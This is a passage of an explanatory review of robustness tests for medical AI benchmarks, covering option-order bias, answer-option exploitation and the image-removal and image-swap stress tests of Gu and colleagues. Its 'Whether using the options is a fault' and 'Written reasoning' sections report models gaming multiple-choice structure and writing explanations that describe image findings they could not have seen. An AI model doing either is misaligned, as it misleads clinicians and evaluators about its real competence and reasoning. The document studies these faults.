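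Neither of two simple remedies worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Telling the model that the options were in random order left the figure at 6.1, and chain-of-thought prompting lowered it only to 4.5. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports that the longer reasoning of more recent models reduced position bias in some studies but not all.

### Averaging over orders

The usual remedy is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities the model gives each option's text. In the example, the averages are within half a point of the model's underlying probabilities, and chlamydia has the highest average. Averaging doesn't help if the model's underlying probabilities favor the wrong diagnosis.

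A question with n options has n! possible orders, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. Testers usually use only the n rotations, as in the table, because these put every option text beside every letter once. This still requires four or five times as many prompts as testing a single order.

Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, a method that needs fewer runs. It runs all the rotations on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. Each answer text appears once beside each letter, so the model's preferences among the texts affect all the letters equally, and the remaining differences between letters are the prior. PriDe then divides this prior out of the model's probabilities on the other questions, which need only one run each. This relies on the prior being similar from question to question, and accuracy fell slightly in some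 cases when the sample came from a very different subject.

For models that return only text, evaluators can instead take a vote over repeated runs. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a prompting method for medical questions that shuffles the options between runs and takes the majority answer. Some of the benefit could come from repetition rather than shuffling. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) controlled for repetition by comparing ten runs in balanced orders with ten runs in the same order, using models that grade text on a five-point scale. Balanced orders improved agreement with human graders in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the models with the strongest position bias, and the other four comparisons were inconclusive.

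An averaged score can be a fair estimate of a model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model is stable. In the example, the model gets a point for chlamydia after averaging. A deployed model usually answers once, with the options in one order, and this one would choose syphilis in two of the four orders. The averaged score describes a system that runs the model four times and combines the results. A clinic could use such a system, but it would have to pay for three extra runs per patient.

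Testing a single option order can give nearly the same average as testing several, even when many individual answers depend on the order. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias with an "unknown" option, using three rotations of the options for each question. The abstention rate in one fixed order was only 0.21 percentage points from the average over all three. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining solely because the options had moved.

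### Reordering medical questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, reported one of the largest effects of reordering in medicine. They tested the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, on 4,183 questions from MedMCQA and 1,000 from PubMedQA, a set of research questions answered yes, no or maybe. They ran the reordering test on the smaller model with MedMCQA.

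| Change to the options | Accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | – | – |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 20.3 | 57.8% |
| All rotated by one place | 20.2% | 27.4 | 72.9% |
| All rotated by two places | 21.9% | 25.7 | 69.7% |
| Distractors swapped, correct answer left in place | 47.6% | 0.0 | 36.1% |

The paper's headline flip rate under shuffling, 59.1%, is the mean of these four changes. In one example, the model had to pick which of four arteries supplying the nose is not a branch of the external carotid. It correctly chose B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. After a shuffle moved that artery to A, the model chose B again, which was now a different artery.

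There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. After both rotations, the model scored below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. In a separate experiment on 1,000 MedMCQA questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the same model on four orderings of each question, and it averaged 45.1% per ordering with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. The paper's text also gives a drop of 8.9 points for swapped distractors, but its table gives zero. A breakdown of consistency lists 16.9% of questions as having five different answers in five orders. With only four options, that is impossible unless some responses were unreadable, and fewer than 2.5% were.

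A scoring error could explain much of this. If the scoring program compared letters instead of option texts, it would count a flip when a model correctly chose the same answer after it moved from A to D. The published figures are not enough to confirm this, but they make 59.1% an unreliable estimate.

The four-ordering experiment did convert the letters back and still found some instability. Agreement across orderings averaged 70%, and a majority vote scored 49.0%, about 4 points above the average single ordering. The model also clearly preferred A, choosing it on 45.9% of the questions although A was correct on 32.2%. With three worked examples in the prompt, it chose A on 76%.

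The preference nearly disappeared when Sadanandan and Behzadan ignored the model's written answer and took the letter with the highest probability. But *Bits or permutations?* cites earlier work that found written answers less sensitive to reordering than letter probabilities when the two disagreed. A result for one way of reading the answer may therefore not hold for another.

Most other medical tests have found much smaller changes in accuracy. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed average accuracy across six medical datasets by less than 1 point for both DeepSeek V3 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found no detectable effect for three of four models on 100 MedQA questions. The fourth, GPT-5.5, rose from 94% to 98%, but a difference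 of four questions could easily be chance.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) is an exception. It reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 200 MedQA questions fell from 76.5% to 32.0% when the options were reordered. The model chose the same option text in both orders only 28.5% of the time, about as often as two independent random guesses would match. Such low agreement is hard to believe for a model that first answered three quarters of the questions correctly, so this result needs replication too.

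Reordering still affects some strong models. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, ran most of its multiple-choice questions once in the original order and twice in random orders. Scores varied between runs even for leading models, and varied more for small ones. Some of that variation is chance, but reordering affected Grok 4's scores on one benchmark, M-ARC, more than random sampling did. *Medmarks* also cites evidence that vision-language models are sensitive to option order on medical image questions. Outside medicine, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models including GPT-5.6 Sol judge candidate answers to questions about videos. Position bias was smaller in the newest models but had not disappeared.

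In *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) evaluated the accuracy and robustness of the ten best models on MedBench, a Chinese medical benchmark, between June and December 2024. Each multiple-choice question appeared five times, with the correct answer at A, B, C, D and E in turn. Accuracy is the share of all these versions that a model answered correctly, so a preference for one letter largely averages out. Robustness is the share of questions on which the model's answer stayed the same when the options moved.

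| Subject | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Healthcare safety and ethics | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Robustness is higher than accuracy for medical knowledge, so the robustness score must count cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Elsewhere, Jiang and colleagues describe a stricter rule for questions with several correct answers, under which a response counts only if it is right in all ten orders of the options. But a score under that rule could not exceed accuracy.

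They call the 0.79 for safety and ethics "alarming". It means that the answer changed at least once on about a fifth of the questions. The standard is demanding, because one deviation in five versions counts as a failure. A model that gave its usual answer 95% of the time, independently on each version, would have a robustness of only 0.95^5, or 0.77. The figures are also averages over ten models, so some may have been much more stable than others. But the gap between the two subjects is informative, because the models had similar accuracy on both and were much less consistent on ethics. Ethical questions may more often have two defensible options, which would leave the model less certain, so a weak preference for a letter could determine its answer.

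### Hiding the options

Reordering the options can't reveal whether their text gives the answer away. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested this by giving three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions. When the correct option was placed in each of the four positions in turn, average accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of accuracy in the original order. The models were detecting something about the correct option that shuffling doesn't remove.

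*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025; also at ICML 2026) reports the largest test of what models gain from seeing the options. It tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MedMCQA, though most of the others covered mathematics, science, economics or general knowledge. It presented questions in four main ways, along with versions in which NOTA sometimes replaced the correct answer.

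| What the model receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| Question only | Reasons, then gives its own answer |
| Question and options together | Reasons with the options in view, then chooses |
| Question first, options later | Reasons without the options, then chooses |
| Options only | Reasons without the question, then chooses |

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw only the question. Raman and colleagues report an even larger gap for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 is an exception because it scored 77.3% without options and so could gain at most 22.7 points.

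Some of this gap is luck, because a model that doesn't know the answer can guess from a list but not from nothing. Raman and colleagues therefore subtract the gain expected from guessing. If a model's accuracy is F without options and M with k options, their measure of exploitation is

E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k]

The part in brackets is the score of a test-taker who knows the answer to a share F of the questions and guesses the rest at random. For example, a model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four. If it actually scores 90%, E is 20 points. Nearly every model had a positive E, and reasoning models generally had the highest. The reasoning models with the largest E were mostly small. Nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so E tended to be largest for those that scored lowest without them.

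A reasoning model sometimes gets a question right with answer options and wrong without them. Raman and colleagues found that only about 23% of these cases were explained by the model working out an answer and then picking the closest option, which would correct small errors.

Reasoning models can make more use of the answer options because they can work through them before answering. They can test whether each option fits the problem, rule some out, or look for clues in how the options differ. When shown only the options, every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. NOTA substitution reduced the reasoning models' advantage in this test from 12.6 points to 5.3, as we would expect if much of it came from recognising the correct option.

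Multiple-choice scores predicted performance without options well when models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options. This is hard to test on most reasoning models because they can't answer without reasoning again, but Qwen3 models let the user turn reasoning off for the answering step. Even after subtracting what they could gain from the options alone, the Qwen3 models lost more from this restriction than any non-reasoning model did.

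Harder distractors did not reliably prevent models from benefiting from the options alone. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and was designed to be more difficult than MMLU. After adjusting for the number of options, Raman and colleagues found that most models gained less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. However, reasoning models still gained more on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

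The raw gap may overstate how much models depend on the list of options, because a program graded the free answers by checking for a match with the expected answer. That works well for numbers, but it could count a correct answer in different words as wrong. Raman and colleagues removed questions that the program could not grade, including those with phrases such as "which of the following", so the results apply to questions with short, definite answers, which many clinical questions don't have.

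### Whether using the options is a fault

Raman and colleagues call these models "exploiters", while *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2026) uses the milder word "strategic". The instructions of a multiple-choice exam don't forbid using the options to find the answer, and students learn to do it. Ruling out alternatives is also sound medical reasoning, as when a physician considers four possible causes and rejects three on the evidence.

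But the physician has to think of the four causes first, and has no guarantee that one of them is right. For the man with painful urination, the answer options make the diagnosis easier by excluding a plausible alternative. Gonorrhoea is another common cause of his symptoms, and it often doesn't grow in a routine urine culture. A doctor would normally test for both gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The exam question doesn't list gonorrhoea, so a model that initially proposes it can discard it without any medical evidence and move on to chlamydia.

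Hiding the options removes that help but can make the answer key too strict. The key was written only to separate chlamydia from three other conditions, so a model that answered "gonorrhoea" would be marked wrong, although a clinician might well accept it as a reasonable first suspicion. To grade the question fairly without its options, someone would have to decide which other answers are acceptable or add a fact that excludes gonorrhoea.

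The wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of its actual error, according to the conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*. For example, if the correct answer is chlamydia and a model suspects gonorrhoea, which isn't listed, it may settle for syphilis because it has to choose something. Its answer would then wrongly suggest that it confused syphilis with chlamydia.

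Some clinical tasks come with a list of options, such as assigning one of five triage levels or choosing from the drugs that a hospital stocks. Using the options is part of these tasks, and reordering them is a sensible test because their order should not affect the model's choice. A model that suggests diagnoses from a patient's description has no such list, so its multiple-choice score will probably overstate how well it does that work.

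## Removing images and replacing options in image-based questions

A model answering a question with an image can use the image, the written case and the answer options. Testers can remove the image, or keep it and change the options, to find out how much each contributes to the answer. Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research did both in six experiments they call stress tests.

The study first appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and was later retitled *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*. Topol (2026), a co-author of the later version, announced in June 2026 that *Nature Medicine* had published it. His list of models includes Claude 3.5, which the preprint did not test, so the journal's results may differ in other ways too. The figures below come from the preprint and cover OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-VL2.

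### Removing the image

Gu and colleagues first gave the models 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions, with and without their images. They had left out questions whose images were graphic enough to trigger content filters.

| Model | NEJM with image | NEJM without | Drop (points) | JAMA with image | JAMA without | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 13.33 | 86.59% | 82.91% | 3.68 |
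| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 14.94 | 84.84% | 74.93% | 9.91 |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 13.86 | 84.75% | 82.65% | 2.10 |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 9.42 | 80.46% | 78.44% | 2.02 |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 29.62 | 69.94% | 68.89% | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.16% | 25.30% | 7.86 | 38.21% | 32.60% | 5.61 |

DeepSeek-VL2's NEJM score with images comes from a larger set of 947 questions, so its drop is only approximate.

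Some drop in accuracy is expected when the image is removed, because the model has less information. But GPT-5 kept 84% of its NEJM score and 96% of its JAMA score, and that remaining accuracy needs explaining. For JAMA, the simplest explanation is that the text is usually enough. Clinicians judged most of these questions solvable from the text, so a model that answers them without the image may just be using the written case correctly.

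Removing the images also reveals differences between models that score similarly on the ordinary benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored within two points of each other on JAMA with images, but without them Gemini lost 10 points and the other two lost 2 to 4. Gemini may make more use of the images, or it may be more likely to refuse to answer when one is missing. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a refusal and a wrong diagnosis both score zero.

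GPT-4o lost the least accuracy on JAMA and by far the most on NEJM. The next test by Gu and colleagues suggests that this is because GPT-4o often refuses to answer when the text gives it too little information. They propose that its small JAMA drop could mean it relies little on visual cues, but a model that ignored images would not lose 30 points on NEJM.

### Questions that need the image

For this test, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. The text of these questions is often just "What is the diagnosis?"

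One of these questions shows a case of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin that causes a distinctive rash. The options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. All five can produce visible skin changes, so a doctor who couldn't see the image would have little reason to choose one over another. The table shows what five of the models answered.

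| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis |
| No image | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Endocarditis | Dermatomyositis | Refused |
| No image, options shuffled | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Endocarditis | Dermatomyositis | Refused |
| No image, "Unknown" replaces carcinoid syndrome | Porphyria | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Refused |

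GPT-5, Gemini and o4-mini gave the correct diagnosis without the image. They also chose it when the testers shuffled the options and moved it from B to E, so they had not simply memorised the letter.

Over all 175 questions, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing among five options would score 20% on average. A test-taker who knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same as GPT-5 did without the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1% without images, o3 37.7% and o4-mini 33.7%.

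These 175 questions account for about half of GPT-5's drop in correct answers on NEJM when the images were removed. If all of them are among the 743 in the earlier test, GPT-5 answered 50 fewer of them correctly without the images, and 49 fewer of the other 568. On those 568, it scored about 85% with the images and 77% without. A model can therefore answer much of the NEJM benchmark correctly without seeing the images, even though the questions come from a feature called the Image Challenge.

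GPT-4o answered only 6 of the 175 questions (3.4%) correctly without the image, because it usually replied that it could not see one and asked for a description. Gu and colleagues say that this may be the more appropriate behaviour, although the scoring penalises it. GPT-4o's results on JAMA support this view, because it kept nearly all its accuracy there, so it was not refusing every question with a missing image. It was not entirely consistent, though. In another example, about a malformation at the base of the brain, it answered "subdural hematoma" with no image and then refused when the testers shuffled the options.

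The other models' guesses are easier to excuse because they were instructed to "only answer with the index and content of the option", and the basic version of the test had no option for missing information. A model could therefore abstain only by breaking the instruction. Góral and colleagues' sums had the same flaw, since they came with two wrong options and an instruction to choose one. Clinicians would still want a model to point out that the image is missing, but this test doesn't show whether GPT-5 would do so if the prompt allowed it.

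Even if the model had to guess, a score well above chance means it had some information about the answers. Gu and colleagues name three possible sources of this information: how common each disease is, which words tend to occur together, and memorised questions with their answers. Many of the questions are on public websites, so they could have been included in training data unintentionally.

The newsletter Ninzaverse describes an experiment in which researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest-radiology questions with the images removed. On the benchmark's test questions, the model scored higher than GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and beat human radiologists by more than 10%. Those questions were held out of its training, so it must have learned regularities in how the benchmark pairs questions with answers. The radiologists had not trained on the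 benchmark, so their lower score is weak evidence about their skill with X-rays.

That experiment shows that the text contains useful clues, but it doesn't establish that the larger models used them. It does make memorisation a less obvious explanation for a high score without images. According to Ninzaverse, the models in the study kept an average of 70–80% of their scores without images, and even more on medical benchmarks. GPT-5's results on NEJM and JAMA fit that pattern.

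### Reordering the options

Gu and colleagues then shuffled the options of the same 175 questions.

| Model | No image, original order | No image, shuffled | Image, original order | Image, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 32.0% | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 33.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 31.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% | 33.7% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 0.6% | 46.3% | 46.9% |

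Gu and colleagues describe the drops in score when options were shuffled without images as a sign that models had learned where answers tend to appear. They also say that every model's score dropped, but o4-mini's did not change. With images, four of the five models did slightly better after shuffling. The researchers attribute this partly to chance, which could also explain much of the drop without images.

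If the drops are real, a general preference for certain letters is unlikely to have caused them, because the correct answers were spread about evenly over the five positions. A model might instead have memorised particular questions in their published order. The NEJM questions that Gu and colleagues print all list their options alphabetically, so an option's position gives no hint about whether it is correct. Shuffling would therefore mainly affect a model that recognised the original list.

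### Replacing the distractors

Replacing only the wrong options is a clearer test of whether the list of options itself helps a model. Gu and colleagues kept the correct diagnosis and replaced one, two, three or all four distractors with options from other questions in the benchmark, then shuffled the list.

| Model | None replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No image** | | | | | |
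| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 38.9% | 35.4% | 26.9% | 17.1% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 29.7% | 27.4% | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% | 36.6% | 32.6% | 24.6% | 17.1% |
| **With image** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 82.3% | 92.6% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 68.6% | 70.9% | 80.6% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 62.4% | 68.6% | 73.7% | 85.1% |
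| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 50.3% | 54.3% | 65.1% | 84.0% |

A few of these scores, such as GPT-5's 24.27% before rounding, are impossible with 175 questions. They must contain small errors or leave out some questions, but the trends are large enough to hold in either case.

Without the image, all four models in the table fall to about chance. Suppose a tester asks a model "What is the diagnosis?" without an image and offers dermatomyositis, trichinosis, Paget disease, subdural haematoma and paraesophageal hernia. Nothing in that input favours one diagnosis over the others. A doctor would have to guess and would be right one time in five, so a model that has no evidence and has not seen the question before should score 20%.

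The fall from 37.7% to 20.0% therefore means that the original distractors were helping GPT-5 find the answer, not that the model became worse at diagnosis. Gu and colleagues call this a "brittle dependency on dataset artifacts", which is a reasonable description of the original score. But a model that stayed at 37.7% with unrelated options would be more worrying, because it would be recognising the correct answer from the diagnosis alone.

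Distractors could give an answer away in at least two ways, one of which is memorisation. Many of these questions have identical text, so only the options distinguish them. A model that has seen the dermatomyositis question in training might recognise it from the combination of carcinoid syndrome, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Replacing those four distractors removes that cue.

The other possibility is that the list of options contains a clue to the answer, even for a model that has never seen it. Someone who writes distractors usually starts from the correct answer and looks for conditions that resemble it in different ways, so a reader can sometimes find the answer by picking the option that has most in common with the rest. Unrelated distractors would remove this clue as well, so the test can't distinguish between a model that uses the clue and one that has memorised the question.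 Testers could separate the two by using new questions from the same kind of writer, since no model could have memorised them.

The result counts against one suggestion by Gu and colleagues, that models rely on how common each disease is. If correct answers tended to be more common diseases than the distractors, models relying on this should still favor them somewhat over distractors borrowed from other questions. The scores of 17% to 20% show no such preference. This argument would fail if the testers had borrowed mainly the correct answers to other questions, and the preprint does not describe how they chose among the options.

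Gu and colleagues also claim, on thin evidence, that models can guess correctly from as little as "a single familiar distractor". With three distractors replaced and one left, the four models scored between 21.1% and 26.9% without the image, and only Gemini's 26.9% is higher than random guessing on 175 questions would be likely to produce. Two familiar distractors seem to help more, at least for Gemini and o4-mini, whose scores had barely fallen when half of the original distractors were replaced.

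When the image is included, replacing the distractors instead raises GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. The replacements make the question easier, because a model can use a visible rash to rule out subdural haematoma and paraesophageal hernia even if it can't tell dermatomyositis from lichen planus. A competent reader would also rule out diagnoses that don't fit the image, though Gu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of "shallow elimination heuristics". Their composite robustness score counts both this gain and the fall to chance without the image as weaknesses.

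With unrelated options, GPT-4o scored 84.0%, 7 points behind GPT-5, whereas it trailed by 20 points on the original questions. Even the older model could usually tell what broad kind of condition an image showed. GPT-5's lead on the original questions came mostly from choosing better among conditions that look alike, or from recognising questions it had seen before.

### Offering "Unknown" as an option

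Gu and colleagues also tried replacing one distractor with the word "Unknown". This gives a model a way to abstain without disobeying the prompt.

| Model | No image, original options | No image, with "Unknown" | Image, original options | Image, with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 42.9% | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 45.7% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 34.3% | 61.7% | 67.4% |
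| o4-mini | 33.7% | 42.3% | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 4.6% | 46.3% | 53.7% |

In these scores, the original diagnosis counts as correct with or without the image. But the proper response without the image is "Unknown", which Gu and colleagues mark as correct in their printed examples. A higher score is therefore worse in the columns without images, where a model that abstained on every question would score zero.

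Most models instead chose the original diagnosis more often. The increase is about what we would expect if they ignored "Unknown" and chose among the other four options. GPT-5's original score is what a test-taker would get by knowing 22% of the answers and guessing the rest. With four options instead of five, the same test-taker would score 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.25, or about 42%, and GPT-5 scored 42.9%. Gemini and o4-mini gained somewhat more than this calculation predicts. o3 lost 3 points, which could mean that it sometimes chose "Unknown", but we can't tell how often from the published scores.

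Gu and colleagues conclude that models treat "Unknown" as a weakened distractor rather than a way to express uncertainty. The calculation supports that, but their further claim that models become "more confident" goes beyond the evidence, because accuracy would rise in the same way if a model had one fewer disease to choose from. The prompt also did not explain when "Unknown" would be right. In CLEAR, the medical test with NOTA and "I don't know" options, GPT-5.2 rarely chose "I don't know" even when the prompt explained when to use it, so better instructions might not help much.

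The dermatomyositis question shows how arbitrary these guesses can be. When "Unknown" replaced carcinoid syndrome, which neither model had chosen, GPT-5 switched from dermatomyositis to porphyria and o3 switched from endocarditis to dermatomyositis. Neither change has a medical reason, and o3's score improved only because its new guess happened to match the answer key.

### Swapping the image

Removing an image tests whether a model can answer the question without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it is present. To test the latter, Gu and colleagues replaced each image in 40 NEJM questions with one showing the disease named in a distractor, which made that distractor the correct answer.

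| Model | Original image | Substituted image | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | −31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | −33.3 |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | −24.2 |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | −34.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | +5.0 |

The percentages correspond to 120 trials, not 40, so each question probably counts three times. The examples in the preprint each have three substituted images.

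When the image was changed, GPT-5 chose the new correct answer in just over half of the trials, well above the 20% expected from guessing. A model that ignored the new image and repeated its old answer would score close to zero, since the old answer is now wrong. GPT-5 must therefore have been using the images to some extent. Gu and colleagues argue that models rely on associations between particular images and answers, and that they "fail to revise predictions" when the image changes, but these scores don't support the strong form of that claim.

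If the model repeated its original answer in the other half, that suggests it relied on memory or on the text. If it chose a third disease, it responded to the new image but misread it. The overall scores don't separate these two kinds of error, but the dermatomyositis question shows both.

| Disease in the substituted image | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
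| Endocarditis | Endocarditis | Endocarditis | Endocarditis | Endocarditis | Lichen planus |
| Lichen planus | Lichen planus | Dermatomyositis | Lichen planus | Endocarditis | Endocarditis |
| Porphyria | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Lichen planus | Dermatomyositis |

Four of the five models recognised endocarditis, so those four did not always answer this question with dermatomyositis. None recognised porphyria, and four of the five chose dermatomyositis again. They may have done so because they had memorised that answer, or because the rash in the new image resembles dermatomyositis.

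Gu and colleagues print the responses to three such questions, including 45 answers to substituted images. Of these, 18 were correct, 12 repeated the original answer and 15 named another wrong disease, so more than half of the errors were misreadings rather than repetitions. The three questions are illustrations, so these proportions may not hold for all 40, but counting the answers to all 40 in this way would have tested the claim better than measuring the drop in accuracy.

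The substituted images may also have been harder to read than the originals. NEJM's editors choose images for a published teaching quiz and presumably prefer clear, typical ones. Gu and colleagues used Google's image search to find images of the same type and body part that resembled the original but showed a different disease, and that resemblance makes the diseases harder to tell apart. A reviewer checked that each image was consistent with its label, but that is easier than picking the diagnosis from five options without knowing the label. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap may have changed the difficulty.

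At least one substitute image looks doubtful. The original image showed a Chiari I malformation, in which the lower part of the brain extends through the base of the skull, and the substitute was labelled as a cerebral aneurysm. All five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. If they had been relying on memory, they would have answered Chiari. Their agreement suggests that the substitute resembles Paget disease or that its label is wrong.

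GPT-4o's results are the best evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. It did slightly better on the substitutes than on the originals, which would be surprising if the substitutes were much harder. GPT-5 led it by 47 points on the original images but by only 10 on the substitutes, so some of the newer models' advantage may be specific to the published images, which could have been in their training data along with the answers. But GPT-4o scored so low on the originals that something other than reading ability, such as a tendency to refuse, may have lowered its score.

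As a further control to help separate these explanations, the tester could replace the dermatomyositis image with a different image of dermatomyositis from the same kind of web search, which should leave the answer unchanged. If accuracy fell from 83% to around 50%, the models would either do poorly on web images in general or have memorised the originals. If it stayed at 83%, the drop in the original experiment would be much stronger evidence that models don't revise their answers when the image changes. Clinicians could also answer the substituted questions without seeing the labels, to give a realistic upper limit for the models' scores.

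### Written reasoning

The last of the six tests examined the models' explanations. Gu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. Most of these models already reason at length before answering, so the extra instruction may have added little. Raising o3's reasoning effort on another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, produced small and inconsistent gains.

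The manual audit found three recurring faults in the explanations. Some applied a plausible rule of thumb that was wrong for the case. Others reached the correct answer but described findings the model could not have seen, because it had no image. In a third group, the model went through the image step by step but misread a feature early on and based later steps on the mistake.

The audit does not report how often each fault occurred. GPT-5 also gave some of its explanations only after answering, in response to a separate request. A model asked to justify a guess about a missing image can do little except admit that it guessed or invent a finding.

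### What each benchmark requires

NEJM and JAMA differed greatly when the images were removed, which led Gu and colleagues to ask what medical benchmarks actually test. They drew up ten criteria, each scored from 1 to 3. Five concern reasoning: how many steps it takes, whether it needs clinical background, how much changes over time matter, how much uncertainty is involved, and how the answer affects treatment or diagnosis. The other five concern the image: whether the text alone is enough, how much detail the reader must see, whether location matters, how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the image, and whether the reader must compare several views.

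Three board-certified clinicians rated each benchmark on each criterion, and Gu and colleagues took the median. The clinicians' agreement ranged from 0.67 for the level of visual detail to 0.90 for whether the text alone is enough, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table combines the resulting profiles with GPT-5's ordinary scores.

| Benchmark | Reasoning required | Use of the image | GPT-5 accuracy |
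|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | High | High | 80.9% |
| JAMA | Substantial | Mostly solvable from text | 86.6% |
| VQA-RAD | Low | Depends on the image | 67.9% |
| PMC-VQA | Low | Depends on the image | 58.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Low | Depends on the image | – |
| OmniMedVQA | Low | Low | 87.4% |

GPT-5 scores highest on the two benchmarks where the image matters least and lowest on two that depend on the image but need little reasoning. Other differences between the benchmarks, such as errors in their answer keys, could contribute to this pattern. An average across the benchmarks would hide it, and a developer who reported only JAMA and OmniMedVQA would make a model look better at reading images than it is. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting scores by type of demand and choosing benchmarks that match the intended use.

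However, a rating for a whole benchmark is too coarse for interpreting any single answer. The clinicians rated NEJM high for visual demands, yet GPT-5 answered two thirds of its questions without images. Some of those questions can be solved from the text alone, while others need the image, so the rating can't replace the question-by-question selection that produced the 175.

MIMIC-CXR has no accuracy in the table because its task is to write a report on a chest X-ray, not to choose an option. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on this task, although it had led by 14 points on NEJM and 17 on JAMA. GPT-5 scored 0.140 and GPT-4o 0.153 on a measure of how well the findings in a generated report match those in the radiologist's, where 1 is a perfect match. MedVERSA, a specialised model trained on medical images and text, scored 0.273.

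## Altering the image

Gu and colleagues removed or replaced whole images in their NEJM tests. Smaller changes can show more precisely how a model uses an image. A tester can degrade the image, add something irrelevant to it or, for a scan made up of many images, change their order. A tester can also pair two images, or two questions about one image, that need different answers.

| Change | Example | What a sound model does |
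|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Add noise or blur to an X-ray, or compress the file | Gives the same answer while the finding is still visible, and abstains once it isn't |
| Irrelevant added content | Draw a true but unrelated measurement on a diagram | Gives the same answer |
| Reordered slices | Show a brain scan from top to bottom instead of bottom to top | Gives the same answer, unless the order is part of the evidence |
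| Paired images | Ask one question about two scans with different findings | Gives a different, correct answer for each scan |
| Paired questions | Ask about a finding that is in the scan and one that isn't | Answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other |

Corrupting an image preserves the answer only if the evidence for it stays visible. Slight blur leaves a large tumour obvious but can hide a hairline fracture. Someone therefore has to confirm that the altered image is still readable before a wrong answer counts against the model.

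### Corruption and irrelevant content

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training a model to reason at length makes it more robust. It compares two base models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with six reasoning models built on them.

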